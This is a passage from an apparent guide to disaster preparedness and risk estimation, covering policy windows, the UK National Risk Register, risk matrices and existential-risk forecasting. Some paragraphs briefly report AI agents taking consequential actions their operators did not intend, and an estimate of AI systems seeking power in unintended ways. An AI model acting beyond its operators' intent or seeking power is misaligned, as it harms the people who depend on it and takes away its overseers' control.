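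National relief can further weaken the incentive to spend on prevention. The US federal government paid 11 cents in relief for each dollar of disaster damage before the 1988 election and 59 cents before the 2004 election. A county that spends its own money on a flood wall may therefore be saving money mainly for the federal government. People who have lost their homes need relief, but the government that pays for it has a reason to pay for some of the prevention too.

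Warnings also get lost because the people who understand a danger often lack the authority to spend money on it, while those with the authority hear about it second-hand. Each manager who passes the warning up has other problems and a reason not to sound alarmist. By the time it reaches the top, "this part will fail in cold weather" may have become "some technical issues remain". The Senate committee saw a similar problem in 1999, when company boards were still treating Y2K as a technical matter that didn't deserve their attention.

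The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how easily a warning can fail to reach the people making the decision. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F because cold could stop the rubber seals from working. NASA officials in Alabama objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the original advice. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

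### The short period after a shock

A disaster removes several of these obstacles at once. Everyone has heard of the danger, people can see the results of inaction on television, and no manager can describe it as a technical issue. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the standard account of what happens next in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his view, a new policy needs a problem that officials take seriously, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood. These usually develop separately, but when they come together, a "policy window" opens. It closes when attention moves on or officials feel they have done something.

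A disaster can expose a problem and create a mood for action within days, but good proposals take longer to develop. Officials in a hurry therefore tend to turn to proposals that advocates already have ready, including some first developed for other problems.

Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), examined what he called "focusing events", sudden and rare harms that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. He found that whether such an event leads to change depends largely on whether an organised group is ready to use it. In the United States, a community of scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation for earthquakes, but the equivalent community for hurricanes was much weaker. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 led Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act the following year, after more than a decade of deadlock over similar proposals.

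In January 2005, experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action on the state's levees began only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control with 64% of the vote. However, Healy and Malhotra found that, across all US counties, disaster damage did not lead to significantly more preparedness spending.

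The opportunity a crisis creates can also pass before the work is finished. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a larger programme to protect the city. Its completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so it was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Public concern also faded quickly after Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the fall, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

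Kingdon's and Birkland's accounts are more useful for preparing than for predicting. Nobody can reliably predict which shock will open a policy window, but an organisation can have a costed proposal ready when one opens. Readers of these accounts may also study only the laws that followed disasters and wrongly conclude that nothing else produces action.

### Two cases of earlier action

Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for the Y2K bug, which suggests that institutions don't always wait for a disaster before they act. But Y2K had a fixed deadline, which most dangers lack. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering addressed dangers without one, so they are harder tests of whether institutions can act early.

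In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. This layer shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based on theory and laboratory work, before anyone had found a hole in the ozone layer.

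Damage to the ozone layer was already visible when governments agreed to cut CFCs. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since earlier decades. In the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that the ozone hole had not driven the talks, because scientists had not yet established its cause. That may be true of the negotiators, but the hole probably had some effect on politicians outside the talks.

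The Montreal Protocol is a mixed case, since governments acted after serious damage to the ozone layer but before most of the harm to human health that would have followed. They also had unusual advantages, because a few large companies made most of the CFCs and substitutes were within reach. Later agreements turned the initial cuts into a complete phase-out as the evidence grew stronger.

Asilomar is a clearer exception. In 1971, Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a virus that caused tumours in hamsters into a common human gut bacterium. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different organisms.

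About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safeguards matched to its risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to do at all. In 1976, when recombinant DNA had caused no known harm, the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded.

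Conditions were favourable here too. Only a few laboratories could do the work, the researchers understood the danger better than anyone, and a temporary halt did little more than delay them. They also had a selfish reason to act, since they feared that politicians would write stricter rules if they did nothing. Critics have complained ever since that the people at the meeting were largely regulating themselves and left out biological weapons and wider ethical questions.

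Officials began relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA within a few years, and the work spread to thousands of laboratories without causing the epidemics people had feared. This suggests that the danger was smaller than it had seemed, although nobody could have known that in 1974. It was reasonable to pause for several months to find out.

Institutions can act before a disaster, as several American states have done with laws on advanced AI. It seems to help when the first step takes few resources and the people who understand the danger can take it themselves. Acting early doesn't guarantee the right preparation, though. Before Covid-19, Britain had planned mainly for an influenza pandemic.

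### Questions to ask an organisation

Someone inside an organisation can often find out whether it is waiting for a crisis by asking for a few dates, names and documents.

- When did it last pay for protection against something that had never happened to it? If every major safety project began just after an accident, the organisation is probably learning only from its own disasters.
- Would the budget that pays for a measure also receive the savings? If not, ask whether anyone has added up the savings elsewhere and asked those who would benefit to contribute.
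- How could the measure prove its value in a year when nothing happens? Faults found in tests, near misses and comparisons with similar sites are all useful. "We haven't had an accident" is not.
- What happened to the last written warning from a specialist? Follow it upwards and see whether the person who could have acted on it received the original or a softened summary.
- How do the leaders know that voters, customers or shareholders won't support prevention? They may never have asked, or never have told them what the organisation already does.
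- Is there a costed proposal ready for the week after an accident, and does anyone have the job of putting it forward?
- Which promises from the last crisis remain unfinished, and who is still paying for the work?

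## Listing the risks: horizon scanning and national risk registers

Planning starts with a list of what could go wrong, and governments and companies build such lists in two main ways. *Horizon scanning* is an organised search for early signs of new dangers. A *risk register* is a standing list of dangers that officials already take seriously, each scored for how likely and how harmful it is. Britain's register is useful to study because the government publishes it and because a public inquiry questioned the people responsible for it about what they had missed before Covid-19.

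### How a scan works

Scanners look for signs of danger before it makes the news, in sources such as scientific papers, patents, accident and near-miss reports, and insurance claims. Much of the useful material is dull. For example, a scanner at a grid operator might notice that the wait for a large replacement transformer has grown from one year to three. Nobody has lost power, but if a storm wrecked several transformers, the damage would now take far longer to repair.

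The scanner fills in a short standard form with what she saw, where and when she saw it, what it might lead to, and what further evidence would make it more or less worrying. Most early signs come to nothing, and the last item helps colleagues decide when to drop one.

Experts then sort the entries. One well-documented method comes from conservation, where the Cambridge biologist William Sutherland has run a yearly scan since 2009. About two dozen specialists each propose a few issues after consulting their contacts. Everyone scores the whole list in private, giving high marks to issues that are both important and little known. Members who did not propose the leading issues check the evidence for them. The group then meets, discusses each issue, scores again in private and publishes the top 15. Private scoring makes it harder for a senior colleague to sway the others, and favouring little-known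 issues stops well-known dangers from filling the list.

In 2019, Sutherland and several of the original scanners reviewed their first list. It had included microplastic pollution, which has since become a worldwide concern, and laboratory-grown meat, which still has a tiny share of the market. The review is encouraging but weak evidence that scanning works, because the scanners were assessing their own work and reviewing a list cannot reveal important issues that it missed. Such reviews are rare, so nobody can give a reliable hit rate for horizon scanning.

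Finally, the sign has to reach someone who can act. At the grid operator, this might be the head of procurement, who can order spare transformers. It helps to give that person a deadline for replying, even if the reply is "no action" with a reason. But a warning can reach the head of government and still achieve little. *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), describes how Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that officials were not consistently using the national risk assessment to prevent disasters. He raised the point twice more in 2014, and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

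### How Britain scores a risk

The UK government's current list is the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the government, lists 87 separate risks and eight additional scenarios in the register.

Each risk is the responsibility of a government department or agency, which works with experts to write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst version of the risk that planners consider plausible. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

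The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. The period is two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, because those threats change faster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, explains that officials use data and modelling for accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intentions and abilities against the vulnerability of the target.

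Next comes the harm, which officials score on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment. They combine these into one impact score, and outside experts challenge the results. The scores run from 1 to 5:

| Score | Chance of the scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
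| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Officials plot each risk on a grid, or *risk matrix*, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. A moderate impact means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

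The percentages are more useful than their verbal labels. The government's guide calls a 5–25% chance "High", while Infosecurity Magazine describes the same range as "highly unlikely". Such a chance is high for a disaster, even though it is low by everyday standards.

BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) notes that the two most severe risks in 2026 are a pandemic and the loss of drinking water. Each has a 5–25% chance of occurring and would have a catastrophic impact. The government raised the impact score for the loss of drinking water after further analysis showed much greater effects on essential services than expected.

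Several other changes followed real events. Officials drew on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal when they revised the entry on national power failure. They added "digital resilience failure" after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in July 2024. A country suffers much less by learning from disasters elsewhere than by waiting for its own, but this approach helps little with dangers that have not yet struck anywhere.

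The Cabinet Office chooses a representative set of risks, rather than listing every danger, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as a loss of power or a surge of patients. This is sensible, and the country can still be prepared for a disaster that is not on the list. But it makes the choice of examples very important.

### What a cell in the matrix hides

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can treat very different risks as equal and even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The British bands illustrate how this can happen.

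Two hypothetical accidents, judged on cost alone, both score 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, so they fall in the same cell of the risk matrix. The first has a 6% chance of causing £100 million of damage, an expected loss of £6 million. The second has a 24% chance of causing £900 million of damage, an expected loss of £216 million, which is 36 times as large.

The ranking can also place a risk with a smaller expected loss above one with a larger expected loss. A 4.9% chance of losing £900 million has an expected loss of about £44 million but scores 3 for likelihood. A 5.1% chance of losing £110 million scores 4, although its expected loss is less than £6 million.

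The problem is worse for the largest dangers because the top impact score has no upper limit. A pandemic and a loss of drinking water share a cell in the 2026 matrix, but they would not necessarily do similar amounts of harm.

The different time periods cause another distortion. A cyber attack with a 4% chance of happening in two years scores 3. At the same rate, the chance over five years would be nearly 10%, which would score 4. The Cabinet Office says that using one scale allows "like-for-like comparison", but readers have to correct for the time periods first.

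The likelihood and the impact must also describe the same event. In 2018, a note in Matt Hancock's first briefing as health secretary listed a 3% yearly chance of a pandemic and 750,000 deaths. The 3% came from the three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, but the 750,000 came from the reasonable worst case. According to the estimates in Hallett's report, those three pandemics killed about 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in Britain. Multiplying the note's two figures gives an expected loss of 22,500 deaths a year, about eight times the yearly average from those pandemics over the century, although the population was smaller then.

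A matrix is still a reasonable way to show dozens of dangers on one page. Precise figures for rare disasters would often be spurious, and two risks that are two likelihood scores apart differ at least fivefold in probability, each measured over its own time period. But the cells alone are not enough to divide up a budget, which requires the estimates behind them, including how uncertain they are.

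### Dangers that are too unlikely or too slow

In 2014 and 2016, officials left out of the assessment any danger they judged to have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. Such limits keep the list short, but many improbable dangers can together pose a larger risk. A hundred unrelated dangers just below that limit would have about a 0.5% chance of producing at least one disaster in five years, which would earn them a likelihood score of 2 if they were listed as a single risk.

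The Royal Academy of Engineering, which carried out the first external review of the classified assessment in 2021, advised the government not to let likelihood drive its priorities, because likelihood is so hard to estimate. Hallett agrees. A low probability is a better reason to spend less on a danger than to leave it off the list. The list needs some limit, but writing a page about a very unlikely catastrophe takes little work.

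The five-year period excludes other dangers. A separate national security assessment covered risks up to 20 years ahead until officials merged it with the shorter-term one in 2019. The 2023 register also dropped *chronic risks*, the government's term for long-term problems that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. The register now concentrates on *acute risks*, distinct events that need an emergency response.

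The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, lists 26 slower-moving risks in seven groups, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance, dependence on global supply chains and the effects of AI. All have a full write-up except the effects of end-to-end encryption, which appears only as a title because the government was still reviewing it.

Officials gave these risks no probabilities or scores because there is no single event whose chance they could estimate. They reviewed published research, had experts challenge their drafts, and held workshops on how each problem might develop. They then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. The result is informative but hard to act on, because it doesn't rank the 26 problems for a minister who has money for only three, and the measures it describes may not be current policy. Triggers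 for action would help, such as a level of antibiotic resistance at which a hospital must change its treatment rules.

### AI as a chronic risk

The line between chronic and acute risks can be hard to draw, as it is for AI. In the 2023 methodology, the Cabinet Office gave misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as its examples of harm from AI. By 2026, the government was also warning that AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The register had new entries for attacks on data centres, water systems and the police, but the government still classed AI as a chronic risk.

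In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not promise that it would. He pointed to a separate AI risk register that includes such scenarios and is kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. None of the additions the government described in July was a loss-of-control scenario.

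The classification soon looked doubtful. In September, Narayan told parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that several AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions over the summer that their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had all reported cases. A serious incident of this kind would be an acute risk by the government's own definition.

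In October, officials were working on how to respond to an AI emergency, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which warned that such an emergency could spread faster and more widely than those governments are designed to handle. Officials can do this work without a likelihood score. But the work began outside the risk register, which was only three months old, so anyone who relies on the register alone will get an outdated picture of AI.

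### When one emergency causes another

A register with one entry per danger also tends to miss how risks combine. In July 2019, about five months before the first Covid-19 cases appeared in China, Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor as chief scientific adviser, warned the Cabinet Office that the national assessment did not properly capture how risks amplify one another. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that compiled the assessment, agreed that this was worth exploring.

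The pandemic then became an economic emergency. British economic output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the government's lockdown. Officials had not assessed the side effects of a lockdown in advance because their pandemic scenario did not include one.

UK government departments must now show how chronic risks make their acute risks worse. The government also suggests that other organisations pick several chronic risks at random and write short stories about how they might combine. Random choice is useful because people who choose for themselves tend to pick combinations they have already thought of.

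### The pandemic that Britain did not plan for

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British officials rated pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. This was a mainstream view, and experts across the Western world agreed. The national assessment had only one other scenario for a new human disease. Officials based it on SARS, a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. The expected British deaths in the two scenarios were very far apart:

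| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023, official figures put British deaths involving Covid-19 at more than 225,000. This was about a quarter of the 2019 planning figure for an influenza pandemic, and more than a thousand times the planning figure for an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza.

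The assumptions about the response did even more damage than the numbers. In the SARS-like scenario, basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. In the influenza scenario, half the population would fall ill, and officials left out the effect of any countermeasures. So nobody planned for a disease that could become a pandemic but that testing, contact tracing and isolation might slow. Hallett concludes that Britain therefore gave too little thought to the equipment and skills these measures would need.

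The expert committee that advised on the smaller scenario warned officials not to rely on it, saying that nobody could yet estimate how likely or severe such an outbreak would be. The health department still used SARS as the sole basis for its worst case. For years, the government also claimed in its published registers that a national plan for SARS existed. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed.

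Some government witnesses described Covid-19 as a "black swan". Hallett rejects this description, because SARS and the related disease MERS, which caused an outbreak in South Korean hospitals in 2015, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She is right about the type of disease, though nobody could have predicted the date. She allows for hindsight in accepting that it was rational to list an influenza pandemic and a small SARS-like outbreak, but objects that officials listed nothing in between.

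Hammond told the inquiry that her unit did not have the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios, and that the system relied on adapting existing capabilities to whatever happened. Adaptable capabilities are a good idea, but the country has to have the right ones. If a plan treats mass infection as inevitable, nobody has a reason to build a large testing system. Planning for one more scenario might have created that reason, though it would not have guaranteed the money. Officials also failed to act on lessons from their own pandemic exercises.

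### What the government has changed

Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a range of possibilities for each kind of risk. She also wanted them to consider how to prevent emergencies, how emergencies are linked, and who is most likely to suffer. She said each part of the United Kingdom should have an assessment that fits its own population. Before Covid-19, Scotland's assessment had largely replaced British population figures with Scottish ones, and Wales had no national risk register.

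The UK government agreed that risk assessment should not rest on a single scenario, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. It had already introduced a more general pandemic scenario in 2022. In January 2025, it reported that it had set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience and opened the national assessment to more outside challenge. According to its response to the inquiry's second report, officials have since drafted an operating plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out who will make decisions. In June 2026, the UK Health Security Agency published its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), the agency's first detailed comparison of the main threats to health over the next five years.

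The use of scenarios has changed less. Officials still build the register's entries around reasonable worst cases, and only five risks in the 2026 matrix, including flooding and power cuts, have more than one scenario. The pandemic has only one, although the classified assessment may contain more. The pandemic scenario now covers an unknown disease but still assumes that up to half the population would fall ill, as the old influenza scenarios did. The UK government acknowledges that the real share could be higher or lower. A hospital or council that wants to follow Hallett's advice will therefore have to write some other scenarios itself, including one in which early testing and isolation could contain the disease.

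## Estimating the chance of something that has rarely or never happened

Every likelihood score in a risk register starts as an estimate, and the worst dangers have few or no past cases to base one on. Planners can still learn a little from a record in which nothing happened. They can also break the disaster into steps, study near misses, or ask people who forecast well. Estimates from these methods often differ tenfold or more, so it is worth trying several and finding out why they disagree.

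### Counting the quiet years

Suppose a chemical plant has run for 50 years without a major explosion. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the yearly chance of one by dividing 3 by the number of years without an explosion, which here gives 6%. If the true chance were any higher, 50 years without an explosion would have been less than about 5% likely (0.94^50). The true chance could also be much lower, even one in a million, and the record would look the same.

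*Laplace's rule* gives a single estimate instead of a limit. The estimate is the number of disasters plus 1, divided by the number of years plus 2. For the plant, this is 1/52, or about 2%. The rule assumes that, before seeing the record, every yearly chance from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. That is unrealistic for explosions, and a common alternative that starts with more weight near 0 and 100% gives about 1%. The starting assumption matters most when the record is short. After a new technology's first two years without a disaster, Laplace's rule puts the chance of one in the next year at 25%.

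Both rules assume that the chance is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. They also need a complete count, but people often count the years since the last disaster and leave out the disaster itself. Including it changes the record from 0 disasters in 50 years to 1 in 51, which raises Laplace's estimate from 2% to about 4%.

Planners can lengthen a short record by adding similar cases. Twenty plants with 50 quiet years each make 1,000 plant-years, which lowers the limit for any one plant from 6% to 0.3%. But planners have to decide whether to include foreign plants, older designs or plants that handle other chemicals. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the *problem of the reference class*. One event belongs to many classes, and each class can give it a different probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026)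 quotes Reichenbach but argues that the problem is not real. Another philosopher, Alan Hájek, holds that a probability always depends on how someone has described the event, which may settle the philosophical question but still leaves planners to choose a description.

The choice of comparison group can change the estimate a great deal. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied forecasts of which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. Of the 21 plausible candidates on their 1988 list, three (India, Pakistan and North Korea) did so within 25 years, a rate of 14%. If the list had included all of the world's 200 or so countries, the rate would have been 1.5%. The 14% rate is a better starting point for Pakistan, but even 1.5% is much too high for Iceland. A planner who can defend several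 comparison groups should calculate the rate for each and report the range.

### Multiplying the steps to a failure

Even if a disaster has never happened, the steps leading to it may have. To estimate the chance of such a disaster, engineers use a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back through the failures that could cause it. They multiply the chances of failures that must all occur, and add the chances of failures that could each cause the disaster alone. Adding is accurate enough when the chances are small.

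Suppose a hospital loses all power only if three things happen:

1. The mains fail for a day, which has a 1 in 10 chance in any year.
2. The main generator then fails to run, a 1 in 20 chance.
3. The reserve generator fails as well, a 1 in 50 chance.

Multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000 a year, although nobody at the hospital has ever seen it happen.

The calculation is right only if each number is the chance of that step *given that the earlier steps have happened*. Suppose both generators burn diesel from the same tank, and half of all generator failures come from bad fuel. When the main generator fails, the reserve fails about half the time instead of 1 time in 50, and the yearly chance of losing all power rises to about 1 in 400.

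A flood could be even worse. If both generators and the mains switchgear are in the basement, a flood there would cause all three failures at once. If the basement has a 1 in 200 chance of flooding each year, the total chance is about 1 in 196, some 50 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from an event that was not in the tree. So the first thing to look for in a very low estimate is something the steps share, such as a room, a fuel supply, a piece of software or a tired maintenance crew.

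People also multiply probabilities that are matters of judgement. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), Rose Hadshar describes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AI systems will do more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power in unintended ways by 2070. Carlsmith put a 65% chance on highly capable planning systems becoming possible and affordable, 80% on strong incentives to use them, 40% on safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 65% on some of them then causing the damage. The product is about 14%. Listing the steps lets critics see which one they dispute. But someone who is generally too worried or too calm will probably err in the same direction at every step. If all four numbers were ten percentage points higher, the product would be 25%, and if all were ten points lower, it would be 6%.

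### Learning from near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they may help analysts estimate the chance of a disaster that has rarely or never happened. Suppose a pressure relief valve has prevented 40 explosions at a chemical plant in ten years, an average of four near misses a year. If the valve sticks in 1 of every 1,000 tests, the chance of an explosion is about 0.4% a year.

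Counting near misses is not much use without separate tests of the valve, the last line of defence. By the rule of three, forty near misses without an explosion show only that the valve probably sticks less than 7.5% of the time. At four near misses a year, that means an explosion chance of up to 30% a year, the same limit we would get from ten years without an explosion if we had never counted the near misses.

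People also disagree about what a near miss shows. Before the Challenger disaster, several shuttles had returned with damaged seals. Some managers took this as a sign that the seals could cope with damage, but it could equally have meant that the earlier crews had been lucky. Tetlock and colleagues questioned 34 forecasters in 1997, and those who considered nuclear deterrence fragile also saw more occasions during the Cold War when the superpowers had come close to nuclear war. Their reading of history may have shaped their view of deterrence, or the other way round.

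A rise in reported near misses can also mislead, because it may only mean that staff have become more willing to report them. If an organisation punishes staff when the count is high, they will soon report fewer near misses, and the count will no longer be a reliable guide to the organisation's risk.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Some technical studies conclude that a catastrophe has a chance of one in a billion or less. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the chance of catastrophe *if the study's argument is sound*. To get the overall chance, a reader has to add the possibility that it isn't:

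chance of catastrophe = (chance if sound × chance the argument is sound) + (chance if flawed × chance the argument is flawed)

Suppose a study estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is almost exactly one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The overall chance is the sum of the two, just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the study's estimate. For a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people, the expected loss rises from 6.5 deaths to about 6,500.

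A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

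Large errors also occur where experts have strong reasons to be careful. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The theory was adequate, but the designers' model, their simplified version of reality, was incomplete. Ord and colleagues advise checking theory, model and arithmetic separately, since each can fail while the others are sound.

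Some people feared that particle accelerators might create a black hole or a form of matter, called strange matter, that would destroy the Earth. A study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the danger from strange matter below about two in a billion per year of operation. The argument took around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The accelerator had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth and the stars having survived so far, but people can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they put the danger even lower, at less than one in a trillion, so finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the danger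 was greater.

Extra uncertainty can lower an estimate of a moderate risk as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so nearly any error that matters will raise it. The correction is irrelevant to a risk of 10%, which might become 10.001%. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument could be wrong. Even with a 90% chance that readers should take the study's figure at face value, the overall estimate would be about one in ten million, 100 times the original.

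The weakest part of the argument is the chance of catastrophe if the study is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. The worked example assumed 1 in 1,000, but assuming one in a million would reduce the overall figure to two in a billion. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, and most retractions concern errors that have nothing to do with catastrophe. Still, the argument rules out taking extremely low figures literally, because no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify them. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at a conference in Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva would cause a black-hole disaster.

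Independent arguments are the best remedy, because the danger is real only if all of them fail. Mangano's own published study of black holes used three. The first was that any black hole would decay almost at once. The second was that a black hole that somehow did not decay would be unable to shed its electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. The third, which holds even if the first two fail, was that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Together, these arguments are much stronger evidence than a single calculation that gives a smaller probability.

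### Asking experts and skilled forecasters

Some dangers have no useful record and no measurable steps leading to them, so estimates of their likelihood have to rely on judgement. The largest test of such judgement is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and similar subjects, and 89 *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate on short-term questions in earlier tournaments.

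The participants first forecast alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had written. They could revise their numbers at every stage and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Because some outcomes would not be known until 2100, too late to award prizes, the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts for dates after 2030, and rewarded those who came closest. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed this kind of scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for forecasts that cannot yet be checked against outcomes.

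The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The overall medians below come from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The figures for single causes come from Hadshar and from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with FRI's research director.

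| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts and superforecasters agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes, which can be estimated from a long geological record. For extinction from AI, which has no such record, the experts' estimate was about eight times higher, so they were not gloomier about every risk. But the experts were not a random sample of their fields. Commenters on FRI's announcement noted that 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts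 also dropped out.

Few people changed their minds during four months of argument. The median forecast of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3% among the experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. In a later project, 22 people with even more extreme views spent 50 to 100 hours on the question, with much the same result. Karger said the best short-term question they could find would be expected to close only about one point of a 25-point gap by 2030.

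How researchers ask for an estimate can affect it even more than what respondents know. FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the researchers then showed them the odds of some rare events, the median fell to 1 in 15 million. Some respondents picked the lowest odds listed, so the second estimate isn't necessarily better. FRI has not run the same test on the experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, so nobody knows how far their estimates would move.

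The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. All 38 were short-term questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.6 million.

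Individual participants did no better than two crude rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's and possibly a little better than assuming no change, but it did not beat the trend rule. Short-term accuracy was also not clearly related to views on long-term risk, so planners cannot yet use the scores to decide whether to believe the people who say 3% or those who say 0.38%.

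### Forecasts made decades ahead

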